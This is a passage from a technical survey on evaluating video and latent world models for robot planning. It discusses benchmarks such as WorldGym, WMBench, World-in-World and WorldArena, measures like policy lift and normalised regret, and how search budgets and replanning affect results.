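In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) presented the first version of WorldGym, which illustrates how much the choice of policies matters. They trained a video model on robot data that included runs of the OpenVLA policy in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. They then evaluated OpenVLA in both LIBERO and the video model, with and without random noise added to its actions. GPT-4o judged success in the generated videos.

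| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| With noise 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The researchers conclude that the model preserves relative rankings. It does so among the three noisy policies, and it orders the four groups of tasks correctly for the original policy. But across all four rows, the model ranks a policy that almost always fails above the one that usually succeeds. The correlation is 0.47, and the MMRV is 0.29 in units of success rate. The 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the reversal may be chance, but the model still fails to reproduce a real difference of 0.58.

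The judge, GPT-4o, is probably not the main cause. On LIBERO recordings, it recognized 95% of successes and very rarely labeled a failure as a success, although generated videos may be harder to judge. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the world model is more likely to generate false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

*WorldGym*, the later conference paper by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), compares the model with real robots and reports that rankings held across policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives a Pearson correlation of 0.78 between predicted and real success.

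What such a correlation measures depends on what each point represents. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs three policies on 17 of WorldGym's tasks in five world models. For each world model, it calculates the correlation over the 17 tasks for each policy separately, and over all 51 combinations of policy and task. A world model could score well on both by predicting only which tasks are easy, even if it could not distinguish the policies at all. Testing whether it ranks policies correctly requires comparing different policies on the same tasks.

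### WMBench

Ma and colleagues built the benchmark WMBench from 2,989 recorded robot episodes in eight families of tasks. About half are human demonstrations, and half are runs by checkpoints of the GigaBrain policy. More than 100 teams submitted world models to a related competition. The researchers sampled 324,000 short generated segments from the submissions, chained them 20 to 30 at a time into complete episodes, and had three people score each episode against the real one. An episode gets 2 points if its outcome (success or failure) matches reality, and 1 more if the video is also faithful.

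These scores give some evidence on whether visual quality is a useful proxy. Across the submissions, the score correlated at 0.88 with how consistently objects kept their appearance and at 0.86 with the plausibility of the perspective. Other visual measures were misleading. Background stability correlated at −0.45, because a frozen video has a perfectly stable background but ignores every action. Part of the positive correlation is built in, since one of the score's three points directly rewards visual fidelity. The score also measures agreement on single episodes, not whether the model ranks policies correctly.

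The researchers' headline result for their own model, GigaWorld-1, is a 14.9% improvement in the average of six video measures, from 0.595 for the strongest general-purpose video model to 0.683. This does not mean that the model ranks policies 14.9% better. In a separate closed-loop test on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three competition models, which often predicted too much success. The researchers attribute these overestimates to generated videos that look plausible even when the policy's actions are poor.

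The direction of the error varies, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a constant. The Veo model underestimated success, the competition models often overestimated it, and WorldGym's first version did both, depending on the policy.

### Why optimization is a harder test

A fixed-policy test checks the model only on the behaviour of the policies it includes. In the Veo test, all eight policies were versions of one policy trained on demonstrations from the same type of robot. WMBench uses checkpoints of a policy that also supplied much of its training data. The noise in WorldGym's policies shifts their behaviour, but nobody had optimized them to score well in the model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the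 model.

A perfect result on a fixed set of policies doesn't guarantee that a model will rank new ones correctly. Suppose another model predicts the success rates of policies A to E exactly, so its correlation and pairwise accuracy are both 1 and its MMRV is 0. An optimizer then searches inside this model and finds policy F, which has a predicted success rate of 95% and a real one of 20%. Including F lowers the correlation to 0.65 and the pairwise accuracy to 0.80. More importantly, F has the highest predicted success rate, and choosing it instead of E lowers the real success rate by 65 percentage points. The original test could not have revealed this problem because F did not exist when the tester ran it.

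Random noise was enough to make WorldGym's first version overestimate a policy by 0.41. An optimizer is more dangerous than noise because it selects for such overestimates. L6 is therefore weaker evidence than L7 that a model is suitable for planning or training.

A fixed-policy test can still be enough for choosing among finished policies if they resemble the ones tested. If the world model will be used for planning or training, testers should also run the policies optimized with it in the real environment and measure the gap between their imagined and real returns. Each world model leads the optimizer to different policies, so testers need a new set for every model they compare.

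## Testing the model inside a planner

When a model is tested inside a planner, its predictions influence which actions it is tested on, unlike in a fixed-policy test. The basic measurement is the policy lift, here the success rate of an agent that plans with the model minus that of the agent without it. The result depends on the planner, how it scores imagined outcomes, and how actions are converted into model inputs, so the tester has to settle these first.

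### The procedure

1. Choose tasks whose success a program can check, such as stopping within half a metre of a target. A program applies the same rule to every model, while a human or AI judge may be inconsistent. The agent without a model should succeed sometimes but not nearly always, because otherwise there is little room for improvement.
2. Fix the action interface, which converts a candidate plan into the input that each model accepts. A shared interface makes it possible to compare models that take text with models that take motor commands, although text usually describes an action less precisely.
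3. Fix the planner: where candidate plans come from, how it scores their imagined outcomes, how far ahead it looks and how much it executes before replanning. A planner like the one in the intended product gives the most relevant answer, but failures are easier to trace in a simple one.
4. Fix the compute budget. An equal number of imagined plans compares the quality of predictions. Equal computing time favours fast models, which is the fairer comparison if the robot must act in real time.
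5. Run the same episodes with each model and with no model. If a simulator is available, also let the planner use the simulator in place of the model, to find out what perfect predictions would achieve.
6. Report the success rate, the policy lift and the cost for each task. The cost includes executed steps, model rollouts and computing time.

Testing the agent with and without the model on the same episodes makes small lifts easier to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 200 episodes without a model and in 100 with one, a lift of 5 points. If the two runs used different episodes, the standard error of the lift would be 5.0 points, so the lift could easily be chance. If they used the same episodes, and 12 succeeded only with the model and 2 only without it, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

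The run without a model also needs a definition. Usually the agent acts on the first plan it generates. In a stricter version, it draws the same candidate plans and chooses among them without seeing predicted outcomes. Only this version separates the value of the predictions from the value of considering several plans.

Testers don't have to build everything themselves. The toolkit *stable-worldmodel-v1* supplies standard environments, planning algorithms and baseline models.

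### World-in-World

*World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested video and image generators as world models on four tasks, all in simulators. In active recognition, the agent moves around to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. In image-goal navigation, it has to find the place where a photograph was taken. In embodied question answering, it explores a building to answer questions such as how many cushions are on a sofa. In manipulation, it controls a robot arm that pushes buttons, slides a block, puts a part on a peg or stacks cups.

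| Task | Test set | Measure of success | Candidates per decision | Actions per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition | 551 episodes | Correct object category | 2 | 4 |
| Image-goal navigation | 144 episodes | Within 0.5 m of the goal | 3 | 5 |
| Question answering | 184 questions | Language model's grade, 0 to 100 | 3 | 14 |
| Manipulation | 200 episodes | Task completed | 5 | 5 or 50 |

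All four tasks use the same planning loop. A proposal policy, usually a vision-language model, looks at the current observation o and the goal g and suggests M candidate plans A₁ to A_M. The action interface turns each plan into a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level actions, depending on what the world model accepts. The model then predicts the images Ôₘ that would follow. A second component, the revision policy, scores each plan together with its predicted images. If the decision is a sequence of actions, it typically picks

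m⋆ = the m with the highest score S(Aₘ, Ôₘ | o, g).

The agent executes the chosen plan, or the first part of it, then replans from its new observation. In navigation, it executes three of the five planned actions before replanning. The search uses far fewer rollouts than a typical CEM search, which uses thousands.

The researchers tested two image generators, a model built for navigation and several general video generators, including Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), Wan and the commercial Runway Gen4. They ran most of the video generators both as released and after further training on recorded actions and observations, which they call post-training. The post-training data for navigation, recognition and question answering came from buildings that do not appear in the test. The table gives some of the results with a vision-language model as the proposal policy.

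| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Question score | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 45.7 | 44.5% |
| SVD, as released | 57.7% | 40.3% | 46.9 | 44.0% |
| SVD, post-trained | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.4 | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1, as released | 58.3% | 38.2% | 45.7 | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, post-trained | 62.6% | 45.1% | 48.2 | |
| Wan2.2 (14B), as released | 59.5% | 43.1% | 47.2 | |
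| Wan2.2 (14B), post-trained | 62.4% | 46.5% | 48.4 | |
| Runway Gen4, as released | 64.8% | | | |

The lift is clear in recognition, where it reaches 14.5 points, and fairly clear in navigation, where it reaches 11. In manipulation, the best lift with this proposal policy is 2 points, or four episodes out of 200, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the motion of a robot arm and contact between objects are harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

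Their own results complicate this explanation, because the gain also depends on which agent uses the model. In manipulation, post-trained SVD raised success from 24.0% to 44.7% when the plans came from a different policy, trained to output continuous arm movements. The vision-language model had been given the exact positions of the objects, so it may have had less to gain from predicted images. In navigation, post-trained Wan2.1 raised the success of a simple hand-written policy from 2.1% to 22.9%. That gain of almost 21 points is about twice the vision-language model's gain from Wan2.1, but the policy's success rate is still well below the 35.4% that the vision-language model achieved alone.

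Better predictions may not explain the whole gain either. In recognition, the predicted images also serve as extra views of the object, so some of the gain may come from better recognition rather than better plans. Navigation is a better test of planning because the model only helps to choose actions. Even there, the baseline agent acts directly, while the agent with a model compares three candidate plans. With the released SVD, navigation success rose by 5 points, although the paper lists an image as the model's only control input, with no text or action. Unless that image somehow encodes the candidate action, SVD's predictions can't distinguish the plans. The stricter baseline would show whether comparing candidates is enough to produce this gain.

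### Visual quality, training data and compute

Zhang and colleagues compared success in active recognition with the visual quality and controllability of the generated videos. Visual quality was the average of an aesthetic score and an image-quality score, both trained to match human preferences. Controllability was the similarity between the predicted images and the real images that followed the action. Success rose more clearly with controllability than with visual quality, and some models that made good-looking videos helped little. Controllability measured this way is a form of image prediction accuracy, so accuracy can be informative when models differ widely in how well they follow actions.

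Post-training improved most of the models. For Wan2.1, success in recognition was 60.3% after 400 training examples and 63.3% after 80,000. For SVD, it rose from about 57% to 61%. The researchers conclude that more action data helps more than a better pretrained generator, since the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2 did no better than Wan2.1 after both had seen 40,000 examples. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. In navigation, Wan2.2 as released matched post-trained SVD, and Runway Gen4 had the best recognition result without any post-training. The released Wan models also receive text while the post-trained ones receive actions, so some of the improvement may come from more precise instructions.

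A world model can help an agent even when its training data come from buildings unlike those in the test. SVD trained on synthetic homes reached 59.0% in recognition and 38.9% in navigation, compared with 61.0% and 43.1% after training on scans of real buildings. Both versions beat the agent without a world model.

More compute at decision time also helped. When the average number of model runs per episode rose from 3 to 11, success in recognition with SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. A similar increase for Wan2.1 raised it from 56.6% to 62.6%. Wan2.1 was better when both had the large budget, but SVD with the large budget beat Wan2.1 with the small one. A comparison that let each developer choose a budget could therefore easily have ranked SVD higher.

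### Lift in WR-Arena

*World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes WR-Arena, a benchmark from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that reports planning results directly as lift. It uses a similar loop, in which a vision-language model such as OpenAI's o3 suggests actions, a world model simulates them, and the vision-language model picks the one that seems to lead closest to the goal. The planning tests include 15 open-ended household scenarios and 47 tabletop tasks, such as arranging blocks in a line.

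| World model | Household scenarios | Tabletop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | +26.7 points | +23.4 points |
| Cosmos 1 | +6.7 | −2.1 |
| Cosmos 2 | 0 | +4.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −6.7 | +10.6 |

The negative numbers show that a world model can make a planner worse, which would not be visible in a table of success rates without a baseline. But each household scenario counts for 6.7 points, so V-JEPA 2's loss there amounts to one scenario and PAN's gain to four. Even if adding PAN never caused a failure where the planner alone succeeded, chance would produce a split of four to none, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. PAN's gain of 11 tabletop tasks is much stronger evidence.

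PAN comes from the same team as the benchmark. The scenarios come from recorded datasets, and people judged whether the plans reached the goal. Gao and colleagues don't describe executing the plans on a robot or in an independent simulator. If the judges saw only imagined outcomes, a model that predicted success too readily could score higher because of its errors. Executing the plans would prevent this.

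### When the model generates the plan

In some benchmarks, the world model produces the plan itself instead of predicting the results of candidate actions. It receives an instruction and an image of the scene and generates a video of the task being done. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, then works out which robot actions would produce the motion in the video. Removing the world model would also remove the plan, so these tests have no obvious run without a model, and the tester has to choose some other policy as the baseline.

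In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluated 14 models on video quality and six of them as planners of this kind. The planners controlled a simulated two-armed robot in two tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell. WoW did best on the bottle task, with a 20% success rate, and TesserAct did best on the bell task, with 35%. π₀.₅, a conventional robot policy trained on real demonstrations, succeeded 77% of the time on the bottle task and 66% on the bell task. The video models are therefore far from replacing a trained policy on these tasks, but this comparison doesn't show whether one of them could improve that policy by checking its proposed actions.

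Shang and colleagues also averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score. Its correlation was 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.360 with planning success. With six planners, a true correlation anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive could produce a figure of 0.360, so this result doesn't show whether the score predicts planning success.

The successor benchmark, described by Shang, Tang and colleagues, in *WorldArena 2.0* (May 2026), adds a second simulator, LIBERO, and a real two-armed robot.

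| Model | Bottle, simulated | Bell, simulated | LIBERO | Real robot, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 38% | 0% and 30% |
| Wan 2.2 | 12% | 20% | 24% | 10% and 0% |
| Genie Envisioner | 10% | 20% | 6% | 0% and 20% |
| Vidar | 2% | 19% | 14% | 30% and 10% |
| CogVideoX | 8% | 16% | 2% | 0% and 50% |
| GigaWorld | 6% | 19% | 0% | 0% and 0% |

Results in the two simulators agree to some extent, but neither set predicts performance on the real robot well. CogVideoX has the highest average on the real robot and is next to last in LIBERO. The real-robot success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per task. With ten trials, the 95% confidence interval around a 50% success rate runs from roughly 19% to 81%, so the real-robot ranking is very uncertain.

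Another test in the same paper, in which models predict touch as well as images, illustrates why results should be reported separately for each task. Wan 2.2 and a baseline policy both averaged 50% success across two tasks. Wan 2.2 succeeded in 100% of attempts to insert a plug and 0% of attempts to lift a bottle, while the baseline succeeded in 20% and 80%.

### Separating model failures from action-recovery failures

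If a robot fails after copying a generated video, the video may have been wrong, or the second network may have recovered the wrong actions from a good video. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) includes checks that help distinguish these causes. It converts videos of robots and human hands into robot actions, executes them in a simulator, and records success for the whole task and for stages such as touching, lifting and placing an object. Every model is tested on the same ten starting arrangements for each task.

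For the robot videos, the table compares average success over eight tasks with a score from PAI-Bench, a benchmark for whether videos look plausible.

| Model | Plausibility score | Success when executed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 98.0 | 5.0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 96.3 | 5.0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 96.3 | 10.0% |
| Wan 2.6 | 99.5 | 22.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 48.8% |

The plausibility scores are all close to the maximum and hardly distinguish the models, while success differs almost tenfold. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had trained on 50 real examples of each task. In one generated video of a human hand, the fingers touch an object without gripping it, but the object rises anyway. A viewer may miss this, but a robot that copies the motion will fail to lift the object.

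To check the action-recovery step, the researchers applied it to videos of real, successful robot runs and executed the recovered actions in the simulator. The recovered actions succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 97.1% for human hands. The researchers also replayed the original actions from 140 real runs, half of them failures, and the simulator reproduced every outcome. So when the input videos are real, the rest of the system causes few failures.

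The check matters because an earlier version of the action-recovery network, trained only on real robot data, succeeded just 71.4% of the time. With that version, even a model that generated flawless videos would have failed in more than a quarter of the trials. Generated videos may still cause problems that real ones don't. Sometimes the robot arm in the video is bent into a shape that no set of joint positions can produce, and the recovered actions put the gripper in the wrong place. These errors come from the generated video, but a check on real videos can't be used to measure how often they happen.

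Measuring success at each stage of a task locates the failure more precisely. When a robot using the fine-tuned Cosmos model had to put a banana in a drawer and close it, it made contact in 60% of trials but lifted the banana in only 20%. Every trial in which it lifted the banana also completed the task. The main difficulty was therefore the grasp, which the overall success rate of 20% doesn't reveal.

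### Comparing with a perfect model

A planner can fail even with perfect predictions, because its candidate plans may all be bad or its scoring may be poor. Suppose each candidate independently has a 20% chance of being good. With three candidates, a planner with perfect predictions and perfect scoring would find a good plan with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five candidates, the probability rises to 67%.

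Running the planner with the true simulator measures this limit directly. If S₀ is the success rate without a model, S with the learned model and S⋆ with the true simulator, the learned model achieves this share of the possible lift:

(S − S₀) / (S⋆ − S₀)

Suppose a model raises success from 35% to 45%. If planning with the true simulator reaches 50%, the model provides two thirds of the possible gain, and most of the remaining failures come from the planner or the difficulty of the task. If the true simulator reaches 90%, the model provides only 18% of the possible gain, and better predictions could help a lot. World-in-World's main results don't include this comparison, but they do show that scoring limited success in navigation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model's judgement with a simple measure of visual similarity to the goal photograph, success with post-trained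 SVD rose from 43.1% to 47.9%, with no change to the world model.

Unlike a success rate, regret also distinguishes a near miss from a disaster. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, scores models by regret. According to API Evangelist's *World Model Gym* (2026), a short summary, it has more than 100 tracks in environments such as Atari games and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The model predicts the outcomes of action sequences and selects a plan. The regret is normalized so that scores can be compared across environments with different reward scales.

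A simple way to normalize regret is to divide it by the difference between the best and worst candidates' real returns. Suppose four plans have real returns of 2, 5, 9 and 10, and only the last counts as a success. A model that leads the planner to choose the third plan has a normalized regret of (10 − 9)/(10 − 2) = 0.125, while one that leads it to choose the first has a normalized regret of 1. Both have a success rate of zero. Calculating normalized regret requires the real return of every candidate from the same starting state, so it is practical mainly in simulators. It also compares only the candidates on the list, so it can be low even if the planner failed to propose a much better plan.

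## How search and replanning hide a model's errors

A success rate measures the model together with its planner, so a wide search or frequent replanning can make up for a weak model. Two models of different quality can then have the same success rate.

Suppose a robot has to find the right corridor and can turn back after a wrong choice. It chooses correctly 60% of the time with model A and 90% with model B. If it gets only one choice, these are its success rates. If it can replan and choose up to six times, and its mistakes are independent, the rates become 1 − 0.4⁶ = 99.6% and more than 99.9%, and the models look equally good. Replanning would not close the gap if the robot couldn't undo a wrong choice, or if model A led to the same mistake every time.

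### Executing the planner's candidates

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) measures how well two models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, choose actions inside a working planner. The checkpoints were released with *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025). With both models, a CEM planner scores each action sequence by the distance between the predicted final code and the code of a goal image.

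The four simulated tasks were PointMaze (moving a ball through a U-shaped maze), Wall (reaching another room through a door), PushT, and a Meta-World task in which a robot arm reaches past a wall. Each task had 144 episodes. At the first decision of each episode, Zhang and Li collected four sets of 64 candidate action sequences:

- samples from the planner's first CEM round, before any selection
- samples from its last round
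- actions recorded in the dataset from similar starting states
- simple hand-built sequences, such as constant or random actions

Each candidate was executed in the simulator from the same starting state. Its true cost J is its final distance from the goal divided by the distance threshold for success, so a candidate succeeds if J is below 1.

Coverage is the share of episodes in which at least one candidate succeeds. Normalised regret (NR) compares the top-scored candidate with the best one and with a random pick:

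NR = Σ[J(top) − J(best)] / Σ[J(mean) − J(best)]

The sums run over episodes, and J(mean) is the average true cost of the set. NR is 0 if the top-scored candidate is always the best, 1 if it is no better than a random pick, and above 1 if it is worse. If four plans have returns of 2, 5, 9 and 10, choosing the plan that returns 9 gives an NR of 1/3.5 = 0.29, whereas dividing the regret by the range between best and worst would give 1/8 = 0.125.

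For JEPA-WM with a small search, the results were:

| Task | NR, first round | NR, last round |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| PushT | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Meta-World | 0.34 | 0.94 |

The score is clearly better than chance in the first round on every task. In the last round it is less reliable, and on Meta-World it is indistinguishable from a random pick. On recorded Meta-World actions, its NR was 1.99, about twice the regret of a random pick.

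Zhang and Li also scored the images that the candidates actually led to, which removes prediction error. In the last round, this cut JEPA-WM's NR from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on PushT. Better predictions would help the final choice a lot on PointMaze but very little on PushT, where the distance between codes is a poor guide.

### What a wider search adds

Zhang and Li then ran the planner on three of the tasks with two search budgets. The small budget was 5 rounds of 64 sampled sequences (320 in total). The large budget, which the released evaluation uses, was 30 rounds of 300 (9,000 in total). The agent either replanned every five steps or followed one plan for all 30 steps. The last three columns of the table describe the finalists, the candidates in the last CEM round of a single plan. All figures are percentages for JEPA-WM.

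| Task and search | Success, replanning | Success, one plan | Coverage | Top-scored finalist succeeds | Random finalist succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze, large | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| PushT, small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| PushT, large | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall, small | 54.9 | 27.1 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
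| Wall, large | 87.5 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

On PushT, the larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% with the same model and score. The smaller search had rarely found a successful candidate, while the larger one usually did. On PointMaze, the smaller search already found a successful candidate in 130 of the 144 episodes, but the top-scored candidate succeeded in only 81. Perfect selection among the finalists would have raised single-plan success from 62% to 90%. The main weakness was therefore search on PushT and selection on PointMaze, which the success rates alone would not show.

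After the large search, the top-scored finalist did no better than a random one, but the score had already helped select the finalists. On PushT, the share of candidates that succeeded rose from only about one in a thousand in the first round to two in three in the last round of the large search. The score must have produced this improvement, because CEM has no other information about the goal. By the end, most of the remaining candidates are similar, which leaves little difference to rank them by. In the same way, entrance exam marks may predict later grades poorly among the students a university admits, even if the exam selected them well.

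The final choice still leaves room for improvement on PointMaze. Coverage there was 16 points higher than the success of the top-scored finalist.

Measuring ranking accuracy only among a search's final elites can also hide differences between models. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared LeWorldModel with a version also trained to predict actions from codes. After one epoch of training, the original succeeded 49.3% of the time on PushT and the modified version 92.7%. Among random candidates, the rank correlation between predicted and true cost was 0.40 for the original and 0.54 for the modified version. Among the final elites of a CEM search, it was 0.04 and −0.01, so both models would have seemed equally bad at ranking in a test of the elites alone. The correlations come from 15 start-goal pairs and one training run per model, so their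 exact sizes are uncertain.

### When even a perfect model fails

A limited search can make a learned model look as good as a perfect one. *IMWM* (Gao, Han et al., 2026) replaced LeWorldModel's predictions with the true simulator and kept the same CEM budget. On TwoRoom, the planner succeeded in 85.5% of episodes with the simulator and 87.7% with the learned model. On Cube, it succeeded in 76.8% with the simulator and 66.2% with the learned model. In 86 of the 87 TwoRoom episodes that failed with the simulator, no candidate in the logged searches reached the goal.

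Gao and colleagues then used demonstrations to guide the search, both as a starting point and through an additional learned score. With the same learned world model, success rose to 99.2% on TwoRoom and 94.7% on Cube. The earlier tie on TwoRoom therefore occurred because the search could not make use of better predictions, not because the learned model was nearly perfect.

A short horizon can have the same effect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner targets 20 steps away but let it look only five steps ahead. It succeeded 40% of the time with the learned model and 41% with the simulator. Comparing results with those from the true simulator therefore helps judge the model only if the planner can exploit accurate predictions.

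A tester can find out whether a wider search would help by scoring a known solution. Jia, Liu and colleagues (*Search or Scoring?*, 2026) did this for failed plans, usually with actions from a demonstration that reached the goal. If the known solution scores better than every candidate the search tried, the search missed it. If some candidate scores at least as well, the scoring is at fault.

With DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures on PushT were search failures, while all 67 on Meta-World were scoring failures. Quadrupling the number of samples raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Meta-World, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. The type of failure doesn't perfectly predict whether a larger search will help. With JEPA-WM, the larger search raised successes on Meta-World from 27 to 34, although this could be chance.

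The source of the candidates matters as well as their number. When Jia and colleagues replaced 100 of the random samples in CEM's first round with actions from similar demonstrations, DINO-WM's successes on PushT rose from 62 to 80 with the same budget. Executing the most similar demonstration without a model succeeded 39 times, so both the model and the demonstrations contributed to the 80 successes.

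### What replanning adds

In Zhang and Li's PointMaze test with the large search, replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0%. But an agent that replans six times also searches six times, so the gain may come from new observations or from more search.

On PointMaze, new observations clearly helped. Replanning with the small search scored 1,920 sequences per episode and succeeded 89.6% of the time, while a single plan from 9,000 sequences succeeded only 77.1% of the time. On PushT, Zhang and Li gave a single plan the same 1,920 sequences, and it succeeded in 48.6% of episodes, compared with 36.1% for replanning, so there was no sign that new observations helped at this budget. A tester who had compared only the small-search results, 12.5% for a single plan and 36.1% for replanning, might have credited new observations with a gain that extra search could explain.

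Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, analysed why frequent replanning can limit the cost of model errors. Let m be the number of steps between searches, E the total prediction error over the episode, and L the largest factor by which the environment can amplify a small deviation in one step. Their upper bound on regret grows with

m × L²ᵐ × E.

If L is 1.5, the factor in front of E is 2.25 when the agent replans at every step and about 778 when it replans every six steps. The same total error can cause a much larger loss if the agent follows each plan for longer. This is a worst-case bound, so actual losses may be smaller. For example, an old plan may stay good for many steps in an environment that damps deviations.

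The benefit of replanning also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Alrasheed and colleagues compared replanning from new observations with planning from the model's own predicted states. Using new observations raised success from 23% to 30% with a five-step horizon, and from 36% to 52% with a 30-step horizon, which was long enough to reach the goal.

### Scoring a step that the agent never executes

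Replanning can also make a usable model look bad. Many planners score a plan by its predicted state at the last step, H, but execute only the first K steps before searching again. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper by Vesessook and Yang, found that this mismatch can lead testers to misjudge the model.

For example, suppose H is 25 and K is 5. A plan that waits for 20 steps and then goes to the goal gets the same score as a plan that goes there at once and stays. The agent may wait for five steps, search again and find another plan that starts with waiting. It might never reach the goal, even if every prediction is accurate.

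In experiments with models like LeWorldModel, Vesessook and Yang scored the predicted state at step K instead, which fixed planning on PushT and TwoRoom. Summing the costs along the whole plan substantially improved results on a wider set of standard tasks. On a deceptive navigation task with a distant door, the best such score led to only 26.5% success, while planning through intermediate waypoints with a local controller achieved 78.8% to 92.7%. A low success rate may therefore reflect the link between the model and the planner, which a tester should check before attributing the failure to the model.

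### An earlier example: MuZero

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examined how much search contributed to MuZero. MuZero learns a policy and a value function as well as a model, and it uses tree search both in training and when it acts. The researchers compared versions that searched at different stages, scoring them on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

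A version with only one step of lookahead in training and no search at evaluation reached a median of 46.7%. Full search throughout training, still with none at evaluation, raised this to 90.3%. In a separate comparison, search at evaluation improved performance by 7.4 percentage points, but only Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and Go benefited strongly. Using 625 simulations per decision, far more than in training, reduced the median reward by 4.7 points compared with the usual budget.

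MuZero's model had helped to train the policy, which could then act well without further search. Switching off search at evaluation measures only what the model adds to each decision, so this result doesn't mean that the model contributed little overall.

The policy can also protect the search from model errors. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested MuZero's search on cartpole without guidance from the policy. The search performed much worse with the learned model than with the true one, and more simulations did not quickly close the gap. The paper suggests that the policy normally keeps the search away from actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

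### Should replanning count towards the model's success?

There is a good case for counting the benefit of replanning, because robots replan in actual use. Users want to know how often the complete system works, and a test without feedback measures a system nobody intends to deploy. Zhang and Li accept this and treat the single-plan test as a diagnostic, not as a fairer version of the main test.

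How often to replan is also a legitimate design choice. Cheng and colleagues developed a rule that starts a new search when observations differ too much from the predictions, with a stricter limit when small deviations are likely to grow. On a real robot arm, planning with this rule succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 of 50 for replanning at every step, and used over 80% fewer model queries.

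But success with replanning is weak evidence that the model chooses well. JEPA-WM succeeded in about 90% of PointMaze episodes with either search budget. Yet with the small search, choosing by score missed more than a third of the available successes, and with the large one, it was no better than picking a finalist at random. This matters where replanning is slow. Zhang and Li cite a real-robot system, V-JEPA 2-AC, that needs about 16 seconds to plan each action.

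Their data also show that replanning mostly did not hide differences between the models. In five of the six combinations of task and budget, the difference between JEPA-WM and DINO-WM was larger with replanning than without it. With the small search on Wall, for example, it was 23 points with replanning and 11 without. The exception was PushT with the large search, where replanning reduced the difference from 5.6 points to 0.7, though the 5.6 points could be due to chance. Replanning hid how often each model led to bad choices, but usually not which model worked better. This may not hold for other models, because the comparison covers only two and they share an image encoder.

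### What to report

A useful report gives the success rate with and without replanning at several search budgets, including the one intended for deployment. It should include a single-plan run that scores as many action sequences in total as the replanning run, to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra search. It should also state how often the agent replans and which predicted step the planner scores.

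Running a planner with an untrained predictor can show whether success depends on the model. In one comparison by Alrasheed and colleagues, such a planner succeeded in 0.8% of episodes, even though it replanned and had nearby subgoals from an expert, so replanning and subgoals could not have produced much success on their own.

The tester should then execute candidates from the first and last search rounds and report coverage, normalised regret, and the success rates of top-scored and random candidates. Results from the first round show whether the score can guide the search, and results from the last round show whether it can be used to choose the final plan. Testing 64 candidates from each of these two rounds in 144 episodes takes 18,432 executions, each from a restored state, so it is practical only in a simulator.

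Better ranking does not guarantee better planning, so these measurements can't replace the success rate. Zhang and Li trained a new score for PointMaze that halved the average regret on a fixed set of candidates. But success fell from 33 to 28 of 48 episodes when the score chose among the planner's candidates, and to 21 when it guided the whole search. The ranking test had included velocity, while the success test used only position. In 25 of the 28 cases where the new score turned a success into a failure, its plan ended closer to the goal if velocity counted, but no closer in position. Testers should rank the executed candidates by the same criterion that defines success.

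## How the objective, the goals and the protocol change the ranking

The result of a planning test depends not only on the search budget and replanning but also on the goals the tester sets and the planning objective, the score the planner uses to compare imagined outcomes. Changing the goals or the objective can reverse the ranking of two models. The best-documented case is LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simple task in which an agent moves around two rooms joined by one door. Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, published a reproduction of it, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, in August 2026.

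### One checkpoint, 84% or 8%

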